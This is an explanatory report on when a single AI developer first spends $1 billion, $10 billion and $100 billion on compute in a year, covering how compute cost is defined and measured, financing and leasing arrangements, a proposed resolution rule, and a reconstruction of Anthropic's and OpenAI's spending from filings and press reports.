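# When a single AI company first spends $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion on compute in a year

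## What compute spending is and why people forecast it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence typically spend more on computing power than on anything else. The industry calls this compute, which means the processing that AI chips do and, more loosely, the chips, data centres and electricity behind it. A developer's annual compute cost is what it pays in rent or, for hardware it owns, depreciation (the year's share of the purchase price) plus running costs. That cost has grown very fast. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's data note for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

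The milestones for this growth are $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion in one calendar year. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, most likely passed $1 billion in 2023, and it passed $10 billion in 2025. No developer had reached $100 billion by December 2026, and the first is most likely to do so in 2027 or 2028.

### What the money buys

A developer that buys compute is mostly buying time on chips. Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. They measure data centres by the electric power they can draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts). They measure the computation that goes into a single model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are individual additions and multiplications. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes both a model's initial training and its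 later fine-tuning in that total.

The chip time goes to research, training and inference. Research means training small or partial models to test ideas for a better design or a better mix of data. Training is the long run that produces the model a company will release. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Company accounts usually combine research and training as R&D, though one can be much larger than the other. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D also took a larger share of OpenAI's compute than inference that year, but the two were about even in 2025, according to the same source.

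R&D and inference compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic saves money by scheduling training around the hours of peak customer demand, so the same chip may be used for inference in the afternoon and training at night. Spending on inference rises with the number of customers and brings in revenue, while R&D spending goes toward future models that may not earn it back.

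Epoch AI broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 62% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year and 57% of MiniMax's in the first nine months. The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings, while Anthropic's are less certain because they come from press reports. Z.ai, which had only $27 million of revenue in that half-year, spent about 95% of its compute money on R&D, compared with about 60% for Anthropic, which had billions in revenue.

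### Why most developers rent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies that own enormous numbers of chips, which they share with advertising, recommendation systems and, in Google's case, outside cloud customers. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses its parent company's data centres in Memphis, and in 2026 it began renting some of that capacity to Anthropic.

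Young companies rent hardware mainly because buying it costs more up front than they have. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme while its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the chips were financed. Anthropic first committed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips for five years. A company created for the deal then arranged to borrow $34.5 billion against that commitment, to buy racks of the chips in stages and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans, and if the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks. The chip supplier Broadcom, which gains from every deployment, agreed to absorb part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt.

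So outside investors pay at the start and the developer pays over time. Ignoring interest, $34.5 billion of hardware spread evenly over five years comes to about $7 billion a year. A headline about the purchase and a statement of Anthropic's annual bill would both be accurate but differ by a factor of five, so the choice of measure strongly affects the date assigned to each threshold.

Renting also saves time. A data-centre site is valuable because it has a power connection, permits and builders already at work, all of which are scarce. Five separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct the buildings for Anthropic's leased chips at five sites in parallel. Google and Meta need such arrangements less because they have large profits and plenty of other uses for any chips their AI researchers leave idle.

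### From dollars to computing power

A simple identity connects the bill to the amount of computing it pays for:

growth in compute = growth in spending × improvement in price-performance

Price-performance is the computing capacity that a dollar buys. For AI chips, it has historically improved by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, a developer that triples its spending in a year gets roughly four times the compute (3 × 1.3 = 3.9).

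OpenAI's history fits this. You puts the growth of its compute spending at about threefold a year. Its data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity in H100-equivalents rose about 17-fold over those two years, or a little over fourfold a year. That estimate is based on electric power and chip specifications, not spending, so the agreement is a real but loose check on the identity.

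If spending triples every year, it grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in about 4.2 years. If chips' performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, it also triples in that time, so 100 times the spending would buy about 300 times the compute.

A few things can throw the identity off. It uses the long-run trend in what chips cost to buy, and a renter pays whatever the market charges this year. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. A developer that tripled its budget and rented at the new prices would have got only about 2.3 times as many hours on the same kind of chip. (Long contracts signed earlier would soften this.)

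The identity also holds only if the spending figure covers the whole fleet, as rent does. Capital expenditure, the money owners pay up front for chips and buildings, covers only what they add. If a company buys $10 billion of identical chips every year at a constant price, its spending is flat, but its fleet doubles in the second year and grows by half in the third. This is part of why the world's stock of AI compute could roughly triple in 2025 while capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%.

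Engineers have also learned to get more useful work out of each chip, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The equivalent gain in training looks small. In a sample of 22 models, Epoch AI found that the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training runs achieve rose only about 1.1-fold a year. The amount of useful inference a dollar buys has thus been growing faster than the price-performance of chips alone would suggest.

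### Why the thresholds interest forecasters

The most direct reason to forecast compute spending is that it determines how much training a developer can do and how many people it can serve. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Cheaper computing has so far raised total spending on deployment. According to Axios, unit costs are falling quickly, but usage is growing even faster.

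Spending is also easier to see from outside than most of a lab's activity. Developers usually keep the compute behind their models secret for competitive reasons, but evidence of large bills appears in filings, loan documents and testimony. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, as one of three measures of the pace of AI development.

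A large compute bill is also evidence that investors expect enough future revenue to cover it. The interest rates in the Anthropic financing indicate how confident lenders were. They accepted 5.75% on the largest block of debt, which Broadcom backs, but asked 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no such backing and ranks behind the rest for repayment. Some investors were clearly willing to bet on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips. But most of the money depended on Broadcom's credit, so the full $34.5 billion overstates how much lenders trusted Anthropic itself.

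Finally, compute spending indicates how few companies can compete. In 2025, Anthropic spent on compute at about 18 times the rate of Z.ai and 28 times the rate of MiniMax. The five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) probably still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, so others still had room to compete. That room could shrink quickly. Epoch AI describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute between them and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, so forecasts of when one company will spend $100 billion in a year depend partly on chip factories and power supply.

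### Does spending track capability?

There is a serious case that compute spending is a poor guide to how capable the resulting models are, which would make it matter less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

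A single training run of 10^26 operations costs too little to explain a compute bill in the tens of billions of dollars. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million to $210 million at an assumed rent of $2 to $3 an hour. That is 3% to 5% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on R&D compute in 2025. Anthropic could have finished the run in about two and a half days with the fleet Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of that year.

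The disclosure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out, in a LessWrong forum reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that the disclosure doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Other developers may train on a bigger scale. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest in its collection, and reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

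Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports more of Kaplan's evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical scores for predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. On Anthropic's index of finished capability, they scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns reward for succeeding, can produce gains like these. Because reinforcement learning also runs on chips, the example is evidence that capability can rise without progress in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that it can rise without more spending on compute.

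The best reply to the objection is Kaplan's own point that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In that model, a lab that quadruples its R&D compute while its researchers' output stays constant progresses about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli argues that with other choices, increased compute still accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. The evaluation group METR had credited that acceleration mostly to help from AI.

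It is also hard to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency nearly doubled each year, which is slower than compute grew. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and many improvements pay off only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a design might save 10% at 10^20 operations and make training four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab would count the larger gain as algorithmic progress, even though it would barely notice the improvement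 without enough compute for large runs.

The objection does rule out ranking developers by how much they spend on compute. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic and nearly as much as OpenAI, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind both in agentic coding. Total spending is a better guide to how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve than to whose model is best in a given month.

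## Deciding what counts as a company's compute spending in a year

Whether a company spent $10 billion on compute in a year depends on whose spending is counted, what counts as spending, which uses of the chips are included, which twelve months are added up and whether the total is corrected for inflation. Some of these choices move the date of reaching a spending threshold by a few weeks and others by several years.

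Because spending grows so fast, any gap between two measures converts into a gap in time. If both measures grow at the same rate, the larger one reaches a given threshold sooner by

log(ratio of the two measures) ÷ log(growth factor per year) years.

If spending triples each year, roughly OpenAI's rate, a measure that runs 25% higher reaches a given threshold about two and a half months sooner. A measure that runs twice as high reaches it seven and a half months sooner, and one that runs ten times as high reaches it just over two years sooner.

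### Whose spending

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending is easy to count because nearly everything they rent goes to building or serving their own models. Google DeepMind's is much harder to separate from the rest of Google's. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps four million were running, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI. Google has stated that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but this doesn't isolate DeepMind's share. The cloud half includes companies using DeepMind's Gemini models, and the other half includes advertising and recommendation systems that have little to do with DeepMind.

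Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. At 40% of four million, it would have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 50%, two million. Whether DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI therefore depends on a split that Google doesn't publish. Meta's lab is similarly hard to measure. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which outside estimates in mid-2025 divided about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems. Later that year, Meta shifted its priorities toward frontier AI and signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so even the total it owned became a poor guide to how much compute its lab could use.

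Counting the whole parent group's spending would avoid this guesswork, because auditors check the group's accounts. It would also include chips that the parent could move to its AI lab at short notice. But the group total includes the chips used to select what people see on Instagram, and it leads to double counting across companies, since a chip that Google buys and Anthropic rents would appear in both totals.

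The choice matters a lot when compute spending is measured by capital expenditure, the figure large groups usually publish. Epoch AI expected the world's AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion on an annualised basis in 2026. If five groups accounted for a little over half of that, at least one of them would be spending more than $100 billion a year, so by this measure a company has very probably passed the $100 billion threshold already.

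Spending is better counted by developer, whether that is an independent company or a division, because the thresholds are interesting mainly for what they indicate about AI development. But Google DeepMind could then cross a threshold without anyone outside Google being able to show it.

### Cost, capital expenditure or commitments

A company's compute cost for a year is the expense of the computing done in that year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives an example from the prospectus Anthropic filed before a planned share sale. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025.

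This measure works, imperfectly, for both companies that rent chips and companies that own them. Rent includes the provider's profit, while an owner's depreciation doesn't, so the same chips look more expensive on a renter's books. Depreciation also depends on how long the owner expects the hardware to last. Servers that cost $30 billion add $10 billion a year to compute spending if they are depreciated over three years, but only $5 billion a year over six.

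The price of rented compute also varies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for compute under short-term commitments, which cost it much more than comparable compute under long contracts. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. A company that rents in a hurry can therefore cross a threshold with fewer chips than one that planned ahead. This is acceptable for a milestone defined in dollars, but it means the milestone does not represent a fixed amount of computing.

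Capital expenditure shows a build-up early, before the chips are in use. Its great weakness is that it leaves out spending on rented chips. OpenAI, one of the world's largest users of AI chips, would have spent very little in 2024 by this measure.

Published construction costs can also leave out most of the hardware. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built the first two clusters of its Colossus II site for $2.7 million per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet has about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, SpaceX would have paid about $3,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly the cost of renting one for two months at $2 an hour. The $2.7 million therefore almost certainly covers buildings and power equipment but not chips.

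Commitments are the most forward-looking measure and the least stable. Reporters drew very different totals from Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gave a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) included chip leases and gave as much as $750 billion. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put the company's chip contracts at $800 billion. A week later Anthropic amended the filing and gave a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

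Anthropic owes much of the money in these commitments however little its customers use Claude, but some of the contracts last 20 years, and some don't start until between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter. The commitments are about 50 times that. If commitments counted as spending, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX alone, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, would put it past the $100 billion threshold in 2026.

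### A worked example

Suppose a new developer with no other compute buys $30 billion of servers and starts running them on 1 December. It depreciates them evenly over five years, at $6 billion a year or $0.5 billion a month. In the same month, it signs a five-year, $100 billion lease for data-centre capacity, starting on 1 January. It uses 60% of its chip time for research and training. The example ignores electricity and other running costs.

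| Measure | Amount for the year |
|---|---|
| Compute cost, research and training only | $0.3 billion |
| Compute cost, all uses | $0.5 billion |
| Compute cost, December run rate | $6 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $30 billion |
| New lease commitments | $100 billion |

All five figures are correct, but the developer has crossed none of the three thresholds by compute cost, one by run rate, two by capital expenditure and all three by commitments.

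In the following year the developer pays $20 billion in rent and records $6 billion of depreciation, so its compute cost rises from $0.5 billion to $26 billion. If it buys and signs nothing new, its capital expenditure and new commitments both fall to zero in the very year when it has the most computing power. Compute cost does lag behind decisions, but it is the only one of these measures that follows the chips actually at work. (Had the servers still been in their boxes on 31 December, the first year's compute cost would have been zero.)

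### All compute, research and training, or one run

The best-documented breakdown of a large compute bill is OpenAI's for 2024, though it still involves some guesswork. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference, or about $7 billion in all. The reports gave research compute as $1 billion, spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled it. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI combines research and training into about $5 billion of R&D because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them.

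Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The inference figure is the cost of serving customers implied by a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Kahn reports that this cost was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that went on compute, it was about 27% of the compute bill. Downing also puts the share at less than a third. Anthropic's spending thus seems to have shifted toward R&D, but part of the change may be a difference in accounting, because the 2025 figures come from press reports and the 2026 figures from the company's filing.

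Total compute spending is a better measure than R&D compute spending alone, because companies can draw the line between R&D and inference differently and redraw it later, which makes R&D figures less reliable. For example, when a model practises tasks in reinforcement learning, the chips do physically the same work as when it answers a customer, yet the developer would book it as R&D. Counting only R&D is still a reasonable option, since it tracks the effort to build better models and doesn't rise just because a chatbot becomes popular. But the gain in relevance is modest. Leaving out inference lowers the bill by 27% to 40% in the examples above, which delays reaching a threshold by about three and a half to five and a half months if spending triples each year.

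A single training run costs much less than a company spends on compute in a year. The cost of a run is the number of chips times the hours they run times the price per chip-hour. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of very roughly $400 million.

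The three low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the three high values give $1.2 billion. But each input's range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and all three inputs are unlikely to sit at the same end. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the 10th to 90th percentile range for the cost is about $200 million to $750 million.

The final run of GPT-4.5 therefore cost about 6% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Even at $1.2 billion, it would have been less than a fifth. The rest of the spending went to other models, inference and experiments, including the trial runs OpenAI needed before starting the final one.

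Both the cost of the largest training runs and companies' yearly compute spending have risen since then. On the same assumptions that put a run of 10^26 operations at $140 million to $210 million, the run for GPT-6 Astra, the largest that Our World in Data lists, would cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion, though it would probably cost less on chips newer than the H100. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the run would be at most 4% of that. If the threshold applied to a single run instead of a year's spending, a company may have first reached $1 billion only in 2026, about three years later.

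It can also be hard to assign a training run to a single year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in 2025, and a run that starts in November can continue into the next year.

### Which twelve months, and which dollars

A run rate scales spending in a recent month or quarter up to a full year. It is the most up-to-date figure, but for a growing company it always overstates spending in the year so far. By You's calculation, Anthropic's compute cost in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to almost $40 billion a year. Its first three quarters together came to just under $19 billion. For the 2026 total to reach $40 billion, the fourth quarter would have to cost about $21 billion, more than twice as much as the third.

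Differences in fiscal years cause a smaller distortion. Anthropic's fiscal year matches the calendar year, but Microsoft's ends in June. If spending triples every year, a company's total for a calendar year is about 1.7 times its total for the twelve months ending that June. Using calendar years makes companies comparable, and quarterly accounts usually make the conversion easy.

The thresholds should be in dollars unadjusted for inflation, because contracts, filings and forecasts use them. Inflation hardly matters over so short a period. If prices rise by 3% a year, $100 billion in 2027 is worth about $89 billion in 2023 dollars, and adjusting for that would delay the $100 billion crossing by little more than a month. Adjusting for the falling price of computing instead would measure how much computing a company bought, which H100-equivalents measure more directly.

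### Hard cases

Microsoft and other cloud companies run OpenAI's models in their own data centres and sell access to them. The developer gets a share of the revenue but does not control the chips or pay for them. It is better to leave this inference out of the developer's spending, because the expense belongs to another company and the only figures for it are outside estimates based on revenue. Epoch AI estimates that including it would raise OpenAI's compute by about 25%, with 50% as an upper bound, and Anthropic's by roughly 25%. At 25%, a developer with a bill of $80 billion would reach $100 billion. Leaving it out means that a developer can appear to spend less by sending customers to a cloud partner, and that crossings may be recorded a few months late.

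Cloud credits that a developer receives in exchange for shares should count as compute spending in the year it uses them. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer in the form of credits, and the developer uses $2 billion of them in the first year. The developer has paid no cash, but it gave up shares for the credits and used computing that it could otherwise have bought only with money. So $2 billion should count as spending that year, and the unused $3 billion should not count yet. Companies with many ties may value the credits at a price that no outsider would pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, are suppliers to Anthropic, investors in it and customers of it, as Forlini describes. The best available measure of the credits' worth is the value that the developer's auditors accept.

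Changes in the value of the shares or notes themselves don't count as compute spending, because they don't buy any computing. Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of expenses came from revaluing financial instruments as the company became more valuable.

When a company rents out capacity, the tenant should count the rent as compute spending, and the landlord should stop counting depreciation on those chips. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Anthropic's compute cost includes that rent, and SpaceXAI's no longer includes depreciation on the machines. Similarly, if a developer rents capacity for $10 billion and sublets a quarter of it for $4 billion, its own compute cost is $7.5 billion. Subtracting the $4 billion of income would give $6 billion, but that would treat the $1.5 billion profit on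 the sublet as a discount on the remaining chips.

The last case is hardware that a financing company buys and leases to a developer, as in the $34.5 billion deal for Anthropic's Google-designed chips. The developer's compute spending should include each year's lease cost, without adding the purchase price. This will matter more as Anthropic expands Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide and manage data centres for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year once everything is running. At the 5.75% rate that lenders accepted on most of the $34.5 billion deal, interest would add about a sixth. Some leases appear in the accounts as depreciation plus a separate interest charge, so the reported compute figure may leave out the interest. It should be included, because the rent an ordinary cloud customer pays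 already covers the provider's interest.

### A resolution rule

These choices give a rule that two people could apply separately and expect to agree on. A developer crosses a threshold in the first calendar year that its compute costs at least that amount, on the following terms.

1. The developer is a company that trains its own frontier models, or the division of a larger company that does so. For a division, judges count the compute it uses for research and training and the compute on which its parent serves its models, whether in the parent's own products or through the parent's cloud business.
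2. Compute cost is the year's expense for cloud services, rent and leases (including lease interest), plus depreciation, electricity and other running costs for AI hardware and data centres that the developer owns. It excludes purchase prices, prepayments, commitments, the pay of research staff and changes in the value of financial instruments.
3. Research, training and inference all count, including inference for people who use a product free of charge.
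4. Compute that the developer obtains with credits or shares counts when it uses the compute, at the value in its accounts. Inference that an unrelated cloud company runs at its own expense does not count. Judges subtract the cost of any capacity that the developer lets to others.
5. The year runs from 1 January to 31 December, in US dollars without adjustment for inflation. Judges convert other currencies at the year's average exchange rate.
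6. Judges use the best evidence available on 31 December of the following year. Audited accounts come first, then unaudited accounts in an official filing, then sworn testimony about a completed year, then press reports of internal accounts, then independent estimates. If several figures of the same rank disagree, judges take the median.

If a company reports a slightly broader spending category, such as Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure", judges should use the whole figure unless the accounts break it down. Trying to subtract the extra items would cause more disagreement than it resolved.

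Early answers can change as higher-ranked evidence appears. Anthropic's figures for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited, and audited accounts for the full year would replace them. For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, judges will probably have nothing better than independent estimates, and two careful estimates could easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold. For a developer with published accounts, most of the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect which thresholds it has crossed. OpenAI's bill for 2024 was $5.8 billion or $6.8 billion, depending on how one reads a press report about research costs, but both figures are well above $1 billion and well below $10 billion.

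## Reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending from filings and reports

Anthropic disclosed its compute costs when it prepared to go public. They were $433 million in 2023, about $2.4 billion in 2024, $7.33 billion in 2025 and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI had published no comparable accounts by early December 2026, so its costs have to be pieced together from investor documents, press reports, sworn testimony and extrapolation. They were roughly $2 billion in 2023, $7 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025, and OpenAI expected $50 billion in 2026.

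### Which evidence to trust

Audited accounts in a securities filing are the best evidence of what a company spent. Outside accountants have checked the figures, and US law makes a company liable to people who buy its shares on the basis of a materially false registration statement. That statement, called Form S-1, contains the prospectus and must include three years of audited annual results, or two if the company is young and has modest revenue. Anthropic left the box for such companies blank on the cover of its October filing, so it had to show three years, which is presumably why its series begins in 2023.

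The quarterly figures in the same document are normally unaudited, which makes them slightly less reliable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't vouch for anything in the document. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carries the standard notice that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Another notice says the information may change, which matters much more for future commitments than for past expenses. Anthropic's stated commitments rose from $518 billion in a September draft to $895.4 billion in November, but its reported spending for 2025 did not change.

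Sworn testimony ranks next when it concerns a completed year, because a witness who lies about a known cost risks prosecution. An oath adds much less to the reliability of a forecast, since an executive who predicts $50 billion of spending in good faith and then spends $40 billion hasn't lied. Testimony also lacks accounting notes, so a listener can't tell whether "compute" includes, for example, deposits on next year's chips.

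Suppliers' filings are as carefully prepared as any others, but they cover only the supplier's business, so they are most useful for estimating the minimum a customer spent. For example, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from a firm that tracks private companies, takes the terms of Anthropic's $1.25-billion-a-month deal with SpaceX from SpaceX's prospectus. At the full rate, the deal comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

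Adding up entries from several suppliers' filings would mix years and leave out some suppliers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, traced the company that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic and found its roughly $35 billion of debt spread across four other companies' filings. A CoreWeave contract with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, appears in a company press release but in none of its SEC filings. Other entries concern later years. For example, the July filing of TeraWulf, a data-centre company, includes a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky that it will deliver in 2027 and 2028.

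Investor documents seen by journalists rank below these. They can contain real internal accounts, but companies write them to raise money, the figures for recent months are often projections, and journalists usually report a few numbers without the notes that define them.

Independent analysts' estimates rank last, although analysts are often more careful than the press about what a number means. Grading each figure is better than grading each publication, because one publication can contain both reported figures and estimates. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm that covers private companies, gives Anthropic's compute expense to the nearest million dollars from the filing, but its figure of $80 billion for annualised revenue is Sacra's own estimate.

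Several articles with the same number may also rest on a single document. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) both give $7.33 billion for 2025, which they took from Reuters, whose reporter Echo Wang had reviewed a confidential draft of the prospectus. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* repeats the $433 million for 2023 only because the page summarises You's data note. Neither repetition makes the number more certain. Checking it against a different figure helps, and Anthropic's filing allows several such checks.

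### Anthropic's series

The first year is simple. You gives $433 million for 2023.

Reuters reported that compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. It gave no dollar amount for 2024, but the multiple implies about $2.4 billion. If "three times" was rounded from a multiple between 2.75 and 3.25, the 2024 figure was between $2.3 billion and $2.7 billion.

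Total expenses set an upper limit on compute spending. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so it was about $0.4 billion in 2024. Dina gives an operating loss of $2.98 billion for 2024, so operating expenses were about $3.4 billion. Compute spending of $2.4 billion would have been a little over 70% of that, which is high but believable for a company with so little revenue.

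Quarterly spending provides a better check on the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, so the draft's annual total of $7.33 billion leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter. That fits between the $2.05 billion spent in the quarter before and the roughly $3.4 billion spent in the quarter after. An error of half a billion dollars in the annual total would have made the sequence look odd.

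The figures for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtraction. EconoTimes gives $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, and subtracting that from the nine-month figure leaves $2.047 billion for the third quarter. For 2026, the filing gives $8.945 billion for the first half and $9.863 billion for the third quarter. It also shows that second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion was 2.08 times compute spending. Compute therefore cost about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first.

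Spending in the last five quarters was therefore $2.0 billion, $2.9 billion, $3.4 billion, $5.6 billion and $9.9 billion. Quarterly growth was uneven, ranging from about 15% in the first quarter of 2026 to almost 80% in the third. Annual growth also varied, with spending rising 5.6-fold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, spending was 4.3 times as high as in the same period of 2025. You's fourfold annual growth is a fair average of these rates, but an estimate based on any single year would have been quite different.

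Anthropic's spending for 2026 will total $28.7 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third, or $36.3 billion if spending rises by the same proportion again. The higher total looks less likely. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September, an average of about $17.5 billion a quarter. If payments rise during those months, the fourth quarter of 2026 should be below that average.

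### What "compute and infrastructure" includes

Downing reports that Anthropic's compute spending covers both inference and R&D, with R&D the larger part. Sacra notes that the ratio of revenue to compute spending isn't a profit margin on Claude, because the spending also covers work on unreleased models.

Anthropic's infrastructure line excludes personnel costs, which were $1.711 billion in the third quarter, including share-based pay (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). This makes the line a close match for the compute cost that the thresholds use. It may be slightly too broad, since "infrastructure" could cover the storage and networking that any software company needs. It may also be slightly too narrow if Anthropic records interest on leased chips elsewhere in its accounts, a problem that is likely to grow from 2027, when the first chips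 under a further $63 billion lease arrive.

Anthropic paid a premium on its $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, but the size of that premium isn't in the filing. Estimates of how much computing the money bought need a separate adjustment for that quarter.

The fall in the revenue ratio, from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, gives a rough estimate of the premium on short-term compute. If the ratio had stayed at 2.08, revenue of $17 billion would have meant a compute bill of about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than Anthropic actually paid. Lower prices for Claude, which cut revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, explain about $0.3 billion of the difference, leaving about $1.4 billion. If all of that was a premium paid as part of the $5.0 billion for short-term compute, short-term compute cost about 40% more than long-term compute.

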